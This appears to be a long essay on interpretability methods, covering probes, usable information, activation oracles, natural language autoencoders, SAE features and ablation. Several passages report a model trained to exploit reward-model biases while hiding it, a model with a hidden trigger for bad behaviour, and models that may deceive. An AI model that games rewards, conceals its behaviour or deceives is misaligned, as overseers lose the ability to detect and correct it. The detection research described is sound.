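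Defenders of the dictum know from the example of the retina that the presence of information proves little, so they argue from its format. A linear classifier only computes a weighted sum and compares it with a threshold, and many neuroscientists think a neuron does something similar with its inputs. If the classifier can extract the tilt, a neuron should be able to as well. They don't draw this inference from non-linear classifiers, because those can extract things that no single neuron could.

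Ritchie and colleagues reply that a classifier can be as simple as a neuron and still pick up differences that the brain ignores. They cite a study of visual motion in which a classifier was right 86% of the time using scans of V1, but only 65% of the time using V5/MT+, an area that specialises in motion. Most cells in MT+ respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half of those in V1. Later work suggested that the classifier did better on V1 because of a bias in how responses are laid out there, which has little to do with how the brain encodes motion. A researcher who looked for the brain's motion area by comparing classifiers would have picked V1 instead of MT+.

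Failure to decode is equally unreliable evidence. In part of the macaque brain, individual neurons clearly distinguish one face from another, but a classifier trained on scans of the same area could not. de-Wit and colleagues add that classifiers often combine signals from all of V1, whereas a neuron in the next area receives input from only a small patch of it.

Linking the decoded information to behaviour helps somewhat. In one experiment, a classifier could use scans of either of two visual areas to tell which category of shape people were looking at. With scans of one area, the lateral occipital cortex, it succeeded when people answered correctly and failed when they answered wrongly, which suggests that their answers depended on activity there. But activity in one area can predict behaviour because another area first converts it into something usable. Ritchie and colleagues find studies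 that predict behaviour from a psychological model more convincing, though still not conclusive. For example, people categorised an object faster when its activity pattern lay further from the classifier's boundary, as a standard theory of decisions predicts.

### What a linear probe shows in an artificial network

Interpretability researchers call a decoder of this kind a *probe*, a simple model trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Probes avoid some of the problems with brain scans. A typical voxel in V1 averages over about 40,000 neurons, but a probe can take exactly the same inputs as the next layer. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of those inputs, as a neuron in that layer does, so if the probe separates cats from dogs, a single neuron with the same weights could too. In artificial networks, a successful linear probe is therefore direct evidence that information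 is in a usable format. Ritchie and colleagues hold that decoding can't show even that information is usable, which is too strong a claim for these networks.

A probe may find information in a layer's activations that the next layer cannot use. Suppose that two neurons have activations of 3 and 1 for cats, and 1 and 3 for dogs. A probe that subtracts the second activation from the first gets 2 for every cat and −2 for every dog, so it never makes a mistake. Now suppose that the next layer has two neurons, one with weights (1, 1) and the other with weights (2, 2). Their sums are 4 and 8 for both cats and dogs, so no later layer that depends only on these two neurons can tell cats from dogs. In practice, a researcher has to check more than one layer, because in many language models the later layers also receive earlier activations directly.

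A probe can also have access to more information than any single reader in the network. In an image classifier, a neuron often receives input from only a small region of the previous layer, while a researcher may train the probe on the whole layer. De-Wit and colleagues raised this problem about V1. The remedy is to give the probe only the inputs that the supposed reader receives.

### Information for a given family of readers

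Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the reader into the definition of information. Let 𝒱 be a family of readers, such as all linear probes. Each reader *f* takes *x* and gives a probability for every possible value of *y*. The uncertainty that remains for the best reader in the family is

*H*_𝒱(*Y*|*X*) = the lowest average of −log₂ *f*(*y*|*x*) that any *f* in 𝒱 can achieve

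*H*_𝒱(*Y*) is the same quantity for readers that must answer without seeing *x*. The usable information is the difference:

*I*_𝒱(*X* → *Y*) = *H*_𝒱(*Y*) − *H*_𝒱(*Y*|*X*)

If the family contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. For smaller families it can be much lower. In a standard example, *A* and *B* are two random bits and *Y* is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

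| *A* | *B* | Exclusive-or | *C* = ReLU(*A* + *B* − 1) | *A* + *B* − 2*C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Without seeing the bits, a reader can do no better than give each answer a probability of ½, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. An unrestricted reader that sees both bits can look up the answer, so it has 1 bit of usable information. A linear reader computes a weighted sum of *A* and *B*, adds a constant and converts the result into a probability. Any weight on *A* that raises the probability of a 1 in the third row also raises it in the fourth, where the right answer is 0. The same happens with *B*, so the best linear reader sets both weights to zero, answers ½ every time and has 0 bits of usable information.

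Adding a neuron *C* that fires only when both bits are 1 lets a linear reader compute the exclusive-or exactly, as *A* + *B* − 2*C*. The usable information for that reader rises from 0 bits to 1, while the mutual information stays the same because *C* is calculated from *A* and *B*. So processing can create usable information even though it can't create mutual information, and much of what a network's layers do may be to make information usable in this way.

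The result depends on which readers the family includes. A reader that answers 1 unless both bits are 0 also uses only a weighted sum and a threshold, and it is right in three of the four cases. If such a reader can also set a separate probability for each side of the threshold, its usable information is about 0.31 bits. The claim that a variable is "linearly decodable" is therefore incomplete unless the researcher says what the reader may output and how its answers are scored.

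*Readout Representation* (Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) goes further and defines representation by what a reader can recover. A pattern of activations *h* represents a signal *s* whenever a chosen readout π returns *s* (π(*h*) = *s*), regardless of what caused the pattern. Under this definition, if someone sees a rope and reports a snake, the activity in their visual cortex misrepresents the rope as a snake, with the person's own report as the readout.

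Onoo and colleagues used a different readout for their experiments on neural networks. They added noise to the activations of an image classifier, then searched for an image that would produce activations like the noisy ones. In the lower to middle layers, they could recover the original image almost exactly, even when the noisy activations had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the originals. This is good evidence that activations contain a lot of redundant detail. But the search runs the network repeatedly, adjusting the image each time, which no layer of the network can do. Their definition specifies which reader it assumes, and a finding for one reader doesn't establish the same thing for another.

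### Control tasks

A probe may do well because of what it learned in its own training. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict a word's part of speech from a language model's activations. The activations may encode the part of speech, or they may only identify the word, and the probe may have memorised that "dog" is usually a noun. Testing on new sentences doesn't rule out memorisation, because the same words appear in them.

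Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to control for memorisation by the probe. They gave every word a random label, so that "dog" might be a 7 wherever it appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. The language model couldn't have learned these invented labels, so any success was due to the probe memorising them. They subtracted the accuracy on this control task from the accuracy on the real one and called the result the probe's selectivity, which is unrelated to the selectivity of a unit.

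Suppose a large probe gets 97% of the parts of speech right and 92% of the random labels, while a linear probe gets 96% and 70%. The linear probe is slightly less accurate, but its accuracy is much better evidence about the activations. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes for ELMo, an early language model, were not selective. Their control also affected comparisons between layers, because probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate at parts of speech than probes on the second, but much less selective.

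*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel et al., 2020) recommends the opposite, using the most accurate probe available, however complex. The disagreement mostly disappears once the reader is specified. Someone who wants to know how much information is present should use the most powerful probe they can train, while someone who wants to know what a next layer could easily extract should use a simple probe with a control. The probe's success doesn't establish in either case that the network uses the information.

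### Activation oracles

The most powerful readers in use today are language models. An *activation oracle* is a model that takes the activations of another model, the target, as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. The oracle usually starts as a copy of the target. Its prompt contains placeholder words, and researchers add the target's activations to the oracle's own at those positions in an early layer. Anthropic published a summary of this work in 2025.

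Researchers train the oracle on questions whose answers they already know. For some, the oracle has to describe how the target will behave after being given a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions from seven existing classification datasets, such as whether a text is positive in tone. In another task, the oracle receives an activation from the middle of a text and has to produce the words just before or after it. This last task needs no labels, so it can use almost unlimited text.

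The researchers tested the oracles on models with known secrets. One model had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, and the oracle had to name the word. On three of four such tests, the oracles equalled or beat the best earlier method. The oracles had trained only on activations from the original model, before it acquired the secret, so they must have learned something fairly general about reading activations.

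However, a correct answer doesn't show whether the target model or the oracle worked it out. Anthropic gives the example of a model whose activations contain several facts about a user that the model hasn't combined. An oracle trained to guess where users come from might combine those facts itself and correctly answer that the user is Irish, even though the target model never drew that conclusion. The exclusive-or case raises the same problem with a far smaller reader. The problem could also arise with the secret word, if the activations held only some clues and the oracle guessed the rest.

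The question can also suggest the answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles with a simple recipe and found that rewording a question could raise or lower scores by 10 percentage points. When they asked one oracle about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, it confidently made up an explanation about memorable brand names.

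### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted a reader that could describe activations without being asked questions. Their *natural language autoencoder* consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives a single activation vector *h* (the list of activations at one point in the text) and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reconstruct *h*. Training minimises the average squared difference between *h* and the reconstruction, so it rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor recover *h*. An SAE works on the same principle, but uses a few active latents instead of text.

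This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In early trials that started from plain copies of the target model, some verbalizers came to write garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each piece of text. After this step alone, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raised this to between 60% and 80%. They acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases. A verbalizer trained on another model's guesses about what happens inside language models may keep producing guesses of that kind.

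Several checks suggest that the descriptions nevertheless depend on the activations. Paraphrasing them, reordering their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the two models had probably not developed a secret code. Some descriptions also led to findings that the researchers could verify by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found prompts that had been translated into English while their replies remained in the original language.

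The researchers also tested the effect of editing the descriptions. In one test, the instructions rewarded even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activations. Odd answers became more common, and a random vector of the same kind had less effect. But the original behaviour was fragile and apparently didn't occur through the public version of the model. The test is also better evidence that the reconstructor can turn an edited sentence into a vector with the right effect than that the first description was accurate.

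The clearest problem is that many of the descriptions contain false statements. Researchers have the text the model was reading, so they can check any claim about it. For a passage on Korean history, one description named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several positions in the text were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. These findings all concern claims about the text, and researchers can't use the text to check claims about what the model believes or intends.

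One experiment shows how hard it can be to tell where a statement in a description came from. It used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and Haiku had learned to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. The verbalizer's descriptions sometimes named the study. The autoencoder's training text didn't include the invented documents, but its two models started as copies of the altered Haiku, so their weights already contained some information about them, and the verbalizer could have supplied the study's name from its own weights.

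Some evidence counts against that explanation. Autoencoders for a later layer produced descriptions that mentioned particular biases but not reward models, and an earlier investigation of the same model also found no latents for the general idea at later layers. If the verbalizer were only repeating what it had learned in training, the choice of layer should matter less. A more direct control would be to give the same verbalizer activations from a Haiku model not trained on the documents. If the verbalizer still named the study, the name couldn't have come from the activations.

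Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that their verbalizer is less prone to adding conclusions than a model that gets the whole conversation, because the verbalizer receives only one vector. They warn that it could still, in principle, infer things that the activation doesn't encode. The same warning applies to oracles. In the terms of Xu and colleagues, both methods show what a language model can do with an activation, and a language model can compute far more than one layer can.

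### Representations that the network can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) study representations that the network can put into words. The reader is the network's own later layers, which turn the representation into an answer. The content cannot have come from a second model trained to do the reading, because there isn't one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention Lindsey's related finding that models can sometimes report the content of a vector that a researcher has added to their activations.

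This removes one source of error and leaves others. A model that answers a question about itself can draw on everything in the conversation, and may combine clues for the first time when asked. It may also answer dishonestly. And some representations may affect behaviour even though the model can't describe them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. Other methods can detect the trigger in the model's activations, but the model may be unable to say what it is. Being able to report something is thus evidence that the network can read it when questioned, but the network doesn't have to be able to report something to use it.

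### Whether labels depend on the observer

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) makes a more general claim, that labels always depend on an observer but causal structure does not. The claim is part of a debate about consciousness, but one of the paper's examples is an activation vector that someone interprets as "cat". Engineers call a high voltage in a transistor "1" and could have called it "0", but the name doesn't affect whether the voltage opens the next gate in a circuit. Similarly, observers may label an activation differently without changing its effect on later activations.

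The part about causal structure is easy to accept for artificial networks, because renaming the "cat" latent "latent 2,041" changes no outputs. Ma and Kanai concede that scientists must choose which variables to describe, but reply that experiments can show whether a choice was good. The concession matters more here than they suggest, because a researcher can divide one layer into neurons, directions or SAE latents. Whether removing a unit makes the classifier worse at cats doesn't depend on what anyone calls the unit, but the researcher has already decided what counts as one.

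A label that depends on an observer can still be wrong. The philosopher Frances Egan holds that scientists choose labels to suit their audience. Activity in a face area of the brain also correlates with "face-like shape" and with "two dots above a curved line", and on her view scientists choose "face" only because it is the most helpful to readers. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, replies that in at least some studies, what the system itself can tell apart and decode limits the choice. A researcher can apply that test to a network by showing it both faces and drawings of two dots above a curved line. If the later layers respond to both in exactly the same way, a researcher who uses the label "face" is drawing a distinction that the network does not make.

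## What recordings alone can and cannot establish

Suppose two units in a layer always have the same activation, and the network's output is the activation of the second. A researcher records the first unit and the output on thousands of inputs and fits a straight line. The line fits perfectly and has a slope of 1, so it predicts that adding 1 to the first unit will add 1 to the output. But adding 1 to the first unit does not change the output, because no later part of the network uses that unit. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) uses this example in a broader argument about what recordings reveal about interventions.

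The line is a probe that predicts the network's output instead of a property of the input. It will be right on every new input as long as the two units match. It goes wrong only when someone changes one unit and leaves the other alone, as researchers do in ablation (setting a unit to zero or to its average) and in steering (adding a multiple of a unit's direction while the network runs). Recording both units wouldn't show which one affects the output, because their values would be identical. An input on which the units differ would help, just as a ripe green apple separates ripeness from redness. But no such input exists if the network computes both units from the same earlier activations with the same weights.

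### Networks that agree on every recording

Call the two activations *a* and *b*, and consider all the networks whose output is

*b* + *t*(*a* − *b*)

for some fixed number *t*. Since *a* and *b* are always equal, the bracket is zero on every input, and all of these networks output *b*. They differ when a researcher adds 1 to *a* alone, because the output then changes by *t*. If *t* is 0, the network reads only the second unit, and if *t* is 1, it reads only the first. If *t* is −5, adding 1 to the first unit lowers the output by 5. The recordings fit all of these networks equally well, so they determine neither the size of the effect nor its sign.

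Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let *x* be the list of activations on one input and *F*(*x*) the network's output. Take the differences between all the activation patterns that occur, and let *V* be the set of directions that combinations of these differences can produce. In the example, *V* contains only the direction (1, 1), which moves both units together. Now pick any list of numbers *ζ* at right angles to *V* and any pattern *x*₁ that occurs, and define a second network:

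*F*_ζ(*x*) = *F*(*x*) + *ζ* · (*x* − *x*₁)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. For any pattern *x* that occurs, *x* − *x*₁ lies in *V*, so the added term is zero and the two networks give the same output. But if a researcher adds a change *u* to the activations, the effects in the two networks differ by *ζ* · *u*. Unless *u* lies in *V*, that difference can be any number, depending on *ζ*.

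Any statistic calculated from the recordings is therefore the same for all of these networks. This includes correlations, the class selectivity index, probe coefficients and more elaborate scores.

A researcher could record more varied inputs, so that *V* includes the planned change and this construction no longer works. But there are many directions to cover. GPT-2 has 768 activations at each token position in the layer Guo and colleagues studied. They compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, and the differences among eleven patterns span at most ten dimensions. In the median case, more than 99.9% of a steering change's length lay outside *V*. They note that this describes their sample, and that the patterns the network could produce on other prompts may cover many more directions.

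The other remedy is to use something besides recordings. With the weights, a researcher can run the network on activations that never occur naturally, or calculate how it would respond to them. The ambiguity exists only when recordings are the sole evidence, so it matters for a score that ranks units by their recorded activity.

### Three reasons why a probe's prediction can be wrong

The cheapest such calculation uses the *gradient*, the rate at which the output changes with each activation, starting from the activations the network has on a given input. Training already relies on gradients, and one backward pass through the network produces them for a whole prompt. Multiplying a planned change by the gradient and averaging over prompts gives the *attribution*:

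*α* = average of Δ · ∇*F*

Here Δ is the change to the activations, which may vary from prompt to prompt, and ∇*F* is the gradient. The probe offers a rival prediction, *ρ*, which is its coefficient multiplied by the average change in whatever it reads. Guo and colleagues show that the gap between the two predictions always splits into three terms:

*ρ* − *α* = *s* + *c* − *e*

Their examples isolate one term each:

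| Term | Recorded activations | Output | Change | Probe's prediction | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s*, the Stein residual | −1 or 1, equally often | *x*³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 |
| *c*, the omitted-variable term | Two units, always equal | The second unit | Add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 |
| *e*, the edit–gradient covariance | 0 or 2, equally often | *x*²/4 | Set to 0 | −½ | −1 |

The Stein residual arises when the output is a curved function of the activation. The recorded outputs in the first example are −1 and 1, so the line through them has a slope of 1, but the curve *x*³ has a slope of 3 at both points.

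The omitted-variable term accounts for the whole gap in the two-unit example. Whenever the first unit's activation rises in the recordings, the second's rises too, so the probe's estimate of the first unit's effect includes the second's. In a language model, the second unit could be another latent, or the same latent at another token position.

The edit–gradient covariance matters for ablation because ablation changes a unit by different amounts on different inputs. In the last example, ablation lowers the activation from 2 to 0 on half of the inputs and leaves it at 0 on the rest. The output is also more sensitive where the change is larger, since its slope is 1 at an activation of 2 and 0 at an activation of 0. The probe's prediction multiplies the average change of −1 by the average slope of ½, which gives −½. The attribution multiplies the change by the slope on each input and then averages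 the results, which gives −2 on half of the inputs, 0 on the other half, and −1 overall. Steering adds the same amount on every input, so the covariance is zero.

The last example also shows that the attribution can be less accurate than the probe. Setting the activation to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half of the inputs, so the true average effect is −½, as the probe predicts. The attribution is twice as large because it is calculated as if the slope stayed at 1 all the way down. A gap between *ρ* and *α* therefore doesn't show which is closer to the real effect, and finding out requires carrying out the intervention.

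### Tests on four language models

Guo and colleagues did this for GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, with one SAE on one layer of each. They used eleven tasks with short answers, such as naming a country's capital, giving the last letter of a word or adding two numbers. The output they measured was the model's log probability for the right answer. They used 7,063 prompts to pick latents with FDFI, a statistical method that scores each latent by how much it helps predict that output, allowing for correlations between latents. They then measured effects on 1,755 other prompts, comparing only prompts that share a task, an answer and a length. Without that restriction, a probe's coefficient mostly reflects differences between answers and lengths.

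On one prompt, "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that FDFI ranks first for this task raises the probability only to 0.353, although it changes the activations four times as much as ablating the latent ranked 23rd. Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raises the probability to 0.403, so that latent had been lowering it. The gradient predicted both effects fairly closely. But the 23rd-ranked latent made much less difference on similar prompts about Lebanon and Italy. Guo and colleagues also chose the example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required attribution to beat FDFI on the task, and it was the only case that qualified. The example therefore shows that an ablation that changes the activations more can change the output less, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

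The overall results are better evidence. For the latents that FDFI selected, the attribution of a steering change was typically 2.8% to 4.6% as large as the probe's coefficient, depending on the model. If the attribution is right, the probe overstates the effect by a factor of about 22 to 36. Noise could explain part of this gap, since the groups of prompts were small, so Guo and colleagues simulated the ratios that noise would produce if the probe and the attribution really agreed. The simulated ratios were typically between 7% and 23%, and for every model the observed ratio was lower than in all 20,000 simulations. The evidence that the two differ in sign is weaker. They had opposite signs in 27 of the 141 latent-task pairs where both were clearly different from zero.

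In another test, they steered with latents chosen for their large coefficients. The attributions matched the real effects almost exactly, while the coefficients were about 130 to 400 times too large. The match is less impressive than it sounds, because a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small change, and these changes typically altered the answer's probability by less than 0.1%.

Ablating single latents is a harder test because it can change the activations a lot. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient gave the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. The probe scored below the 50% expected from chance only because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as a wrong sign. Their probe reads the latent at the last token of the prompt, so it predicts no change whenever the latent is inactive there,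 even if the latent has a large effect at earlier tokens.

The ablation results suggest that when the probe predicts an effect, it usually gets the direction right. In 331 latent–task pairs, the probe's prediction and the attribution were both large enough to count, and their signs agreed in 217 of these, or about two thirds. Even then, the probe's prediction was typically 7.5 to 11 times the attribution. Averaging the latent over the whole prompt corrected most of the probe's failure to account for earlier tokens, but its predictions were still too large.

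These results cover one layer per model and a narrow set of tasks, and only 23 of the latent–task pairs come from Llama. The attribution is also a local approximation, which becomes unreliable for large changes. When Guo and colleagues steered at a strength equal to a latent's highest recorded activation, the real effect differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size for 4% to 24% of the latents that FDFI selected. At five times that strength, the share was 65% to 74%. The attribution correctly identified the latent with the largest steering effect in all 28 combinations of model and task at a small strength, but in only 5 at the largest strength, where guessing would get about 3 right.

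### Features of the activations and features of the model

The latents in these tests came from SAEs, which are also trained only on recordings, without regard to what later layers do. Interpretability researchers therefore distinguish between *features of the activations*, which describe statistical patterns in a layer's recorded values, and *features of the model*, which the network uses in its computations. A method that analyses one layer in isolation finds features of the activations, which may or may not be features of the model.

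Suppose a network is given pictures of blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. The model's features are then the two colours and the two shapes. An SAE with four latents could learn one latent for each feature, so that two fire on every picture, or one for each kind of object, so that only one fires.

Training favours the second solution because it penalises total activation. Suppose colour and shape each contribute a direction of length 1, at right angles to each other. With separate latents for colour and shape, the total activation on each picture is 2. A single "red square" latent can represent the sum of the two directions, which has length √2, so the total is only about 1.41. Both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly. A researcher who looked at the "red square" latent's examples would find only red squares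 and describe it accurately. But the description would be a poor guide to the network, because no part of the network uses red squares as a category.

Changing the strength of the penalty doesn't solve this, because which solution is sparser doesn't depend on how the network reads the layer. In other cases, sparsity favours separate latents. If three features from one group and three from another are all present at once, six latents fire if each feature has its own latent, but nine fire if each pairing does. The network might still use the pairings.

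Activations can also contain patterns that come from the data and that the network never uses. For example, if a network only adds two numbers, *x* and *y*, and *y* happens to equal *x*² throughout the dataset, a plot of the recorded activations would show a curve. An SAE could learn many latents that each cover a short piece of that curve, but the network would add *x* and *y* in the same way if they were unrelated.

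A network's own calculations leave patterns of this sort too. For example, three neurons might compute ReLU(*x*), ReLU(*x* − 1) and ReLU(*x* − 2), and the next layer might multiply them by 1, 2 and 2 and add the results. For *x* = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the sum is 0, 1, 4 and 9, so the network is computing squares. The three activations trace a bent line in three dimensions, but the next layer uses only one weighted sum of them, which cannot be identified from recordings of the three neurons alone. The first neuron varies most across the four inputs but has the smallest weight.

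One reply is that interventions can distinguish the two kinds of feature. If later layers read colour and shape separately, adding the "red square" direction and adding the "red circle" direction will raise whatever responds to red by the same amount. If the network treats red squares as a category, some later unit will respond to the combination in a way that its responses to red things and to squares don't explain. A researcher can also check the curve in the addition example by moving the activations off it and confirming that the network still adds correctly.

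This is a good reply, and it is the reason to intervene at all. But it is easier to reject a bad candidate with an intervention than to find the right one. Adding a latent that only partly overlaps with a feature of the model will also change the output, so an effect doesn't prove an exact match. The researcher also needs some idea of what output to expect if the description is correct.

Others reply that the mismatch often does little harm, because a "red square" latent and a "red circle" latent together can show whether the network represents redness. That seems right, as long as the researcher notices that both latents are needed. The mismatch is still a problem for someone who wants to explain the computation, because they would describe four categories, and all of their connections to later layers, even though the network has two independent variables.

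### Features that the network computes but barely shows

A signal's size can be a misleading guide to its importance, as the weights in the squares example suggest. Researchers often rely on size, for example when they use principal component analysis to find the directions along which activations vary most and then study the first few. Experiments with trained networks show how large the resulting error can be.

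Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a four-layer network to compute two features of lists of 32 binary inputs, each through its own output. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1. The two features were statistically independent, and the trained network computed both without error on lists it had not seen. Each feature therefore had the same role, determining one output.

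They then measured how much of the variation in the last layer before the outputs each feature explains. To do this, they predicted every unit's activation from the feature's value alone and compared the squared errors with the total variance:

*R*² = 1 − (average squared error) / (total variance)

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the experiment in which the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard feature only about 5%. Plotted along the two directions of greatest variation, the activations formed two clean clusters that differed only in the easy feature, so anyone looking at the plot would think the network was doing something very simple.

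Labelling individual units would give the same impression. Most units responded to the easy feature, which usually explained more of the activity even in units that carried information about the hard one. A researcher who labelled each unit by the feature it follows most closely would label nearly all of them "easy", and might conclude that the network had hardly learned the hard feature.

The bias has at least two causes. One is that the network learns the easy feature first, and features learned first tend to take up more of the variance. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature before the easy one, the gap narrowed but didn't close. The other is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For instance, it can compute the exclusive-or of two bits by checking for "either, but not both", or by checking separately for "the first without the second"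 and "the second without the first". These methods use different intermediate units, so the variance is spread over several patterns, none of which is the feature itself. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs, the gap disappeared.

The bias also affects comparisons between networks. Lampinen and colleagues compared networks by checking which inputs produce similar activations in each. By this measure, a network trained on both features closely resembled one trained only on the easy feature. Some networks trained only on hard features looked more like networks that computed easy features from the same inputs than like others trained on the same task. So the similarity of two networks' activations is not a reliable guide to whether they compute the same thing.

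The hard feature is still present in the recordings. The final layer computes it correctly from a weighted sum of the activations, so a linear probe trained to find it would succeed too. A researcher who suspects that a feature is there can test for it, however small its share of the variance. But researchers can miss such features if they choose which ones to test for by the size of their signals. SAEs probably also favor features with large signals, because a latent that explains little of the variance does little to improve the reconstruction.

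The researchers knew the full list of features only because they had built the tasks, and nobody has such a list for a chatbot. They found similar biases in other kinds of network, including transformers, the kind used in language models. They also found biases with other causes, such as how common a feature is in the training data. But some combinations of network, task and training method weakened or reversed the bias, so a feature with a weak signal is not always a hard one, and no fixed factor can correct for the bias in every case.

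Lampinen and colleagues describe an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which is a technique for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. Someone who recorded the intermediate values without the key would see no sensible relation between them and the data, although the calculation is correct. This shows what is possible in principle, but a trained network need not come close to this extreme.

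### Dispositions that no single unit holds

A unit can also have a clear role that nobody would discover by comparing its activations with the input. Many computer programs, for example, count how many times they have repeated a step. If a unit in a network kept such a count, its activation would depend on how far the computation had got, and the inputs that activated it most strongly might have nothing visible in common. A researcher would probably call the unit uninterpretable, although its role would be clear to anyone who knew the procedure it belonged to.

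Other knowledge in a system may not correspond to any unit. AlphaZero, a chess program, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Suppose it chooses one move over another because a search through hundreds of moves led to better positions on average. Some quantity must record the choice, but there may be none that represents the reason, because the choice came from the whole search. Some of AlphaZero's knowledge about a position does appear in its network's estimates of who is winning, so the same system can hold some knowledge in a readable form and some only in the way it operates.

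Daniel Dennett called knowledge that a system has without representing it "tacit", and argued that some knowledge must be tacit. A chess player may picture the board, but choosing a move on the imagined board is the same problem as choosing one on the real board. If every ability required consulting an inner representation, using that representation would require another ability, and so on without end, so at some point the system must behave in the right way without consulting one. Bacteria, for example, act as though they were trying to reproduce as much as possible, but they do so through a collection of simple reactions, with nothing inside them that represents the goal.

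Knowledge can be spread over many neurons without being tacit in this sense. If a hundred neurons in one layer each push the output slightly towards "yes", their weighted sum is a direction, which is a unit like any other. The difficult cases are those where the contributions come from different layers or successive steps, so they can't all be recorded in one place.

How much of this happens in language models is an open question. A literal chess-style search inside one would be surprising, and researchers have found many directions that represent recognisable things and change the model's behaviour when altered. The argument is also hard to test. If a search for a unit fails, the knowledge may be tacit, or the unit may exist in a form the researcher didn't recognise. Either way, the failure is weak evidence about behaviour. A model may reliably deceive users or pursue some goal even if nobody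 can find a unit for doing so.

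## Removing units to test whether the network relies on them

In the earlier example, two units always have the same activation, and the network's output is the activation of the second. Setting the first unit to zero leaves every output unchanged, while setting the second to zero makes the output zero. These ablations show which unit the output depends on, which no number of recordings could show. Results are harder to interpret in a real network, because removing a unit often changes very little, and this can happen even when the network uses the unit all the time.

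### Choosing a replacement, a measure and a comparison

An ablation replaces a unit's activation with zero or with its average over a dataset, and the choice can change whether the network appears to rely on the unit. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 on every input, and a later cat detector uses it as a constant offset. Zeroing the unit ruins the detector, even though the unit carries no information about the input. Replacing the activation with its average changes nothing, because the average is also 1. Mean ablation tests only whether the network relies on how the unit varies, while zero ablation also tests whether it relies on the unit's usual level.

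Mean ablation, which fixes a unit at its average activation, may give the unit a value it never takes. For example, a unit that is always either −1 or 1 can have an average of 0. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. As they removed more units, mean ablation did significantly more damage than zero ablation, which sets units to 0. One possible reason is that these units come after a ReLU, so they are often at zero, whereas few inputs put them at their average. Morcos and colleagues also warn that a value far outside a unit's usual range would probably hurt performance drastically. An effect that appears with only one kind of ablation is suspect, so it is worth running both.

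The researcher also needs a way to measure the ablation's effect. Accuracy changes only when the network's top answer does. If an ablation lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.95 to 0.60, accuracy stays the same, but the loss (minus the natural logarithm of that probability) rises from 0.05 to 0.51. Loss is therefore better at detecting small effects. However, both measures are usually averaged over a whole test set, which can hide a large drop in performance on a few kinds of input. Measuring accuracy separately for each class can reveal such a drop.

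Removing almost anything from a network may do some harm, so researchers have to compare the damage with that from removing random units. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) trained a language model with 125 million parameters in which some neurons have an unusual form that makes them easier to interpret. Removing all of these neurons raised the loss by 5.16 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms), but removing an equal number of randomly chosen ordinary neurons raised it by 4.63. The first figure alone therefore doesn't show that the model depends on the neurons' special form. A fair comparison uses the same number of units from the same layers, and ideally units with activations of similar size, since removing a unit with large activations takes more out of the network.

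It also helps to decide in advance what result would count against the claim, as Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. "This unit matters for cats" is hard to refute, because removing a unit will usually change some measure a little. A claim that could easily prove false is that, when units are removed one at a time, removing this one will lower accuracy on cats more than removing 95% of the others in its layer. Gradients can predict many ablation effects with little compute, so a researcher with thousands of units can use them to decide which ones to test.

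### Do networks rely on their selective units?

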